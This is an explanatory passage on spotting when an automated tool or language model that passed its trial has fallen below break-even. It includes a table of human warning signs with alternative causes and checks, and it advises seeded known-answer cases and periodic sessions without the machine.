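A machine that passed its trial can later fall below break-even, for example because the work changes or an update makes the machine worse. The first sign is often a change in how people behave. Robert says that people may work around a robot they no longer trust, which can reduce their own performance (*Robot*, University of Michigan School of Information, 2023, an article about the three-error experiment with 240 participants). Each of the signs below can have another cause, so none is proof.

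| Sign | Another possible cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| People ignore alerts | Most of the alerts are irrelevant, and people rightly dismiss them | How many true alerts they ignore |
| People do the work again by hand | A rule requires two independent answers | Whether the second answer ever corrects the first |
| People switch the machine off | The work is easy at that time of day | Results with it on and off, in similar conditions |
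| Shifts get longer for the same output | The cases have become harder | Time per case for people working alone on similar cases |

In an office, for example, staff might start writing their own version of each report before opening the language model's draft. They would then be doing all their previous work and reading the draft as well. If the trial measured success by how often people use the model, this would look like a success.

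These signs appear only if people have noticed that something is wrong. The organisation should therefore keep planting cases with known answers in the normal work, and have people work a few sessions without the machine every few months. If the team no longer does better with the machine than people do in those sessions, the organisation should repeat the trial.
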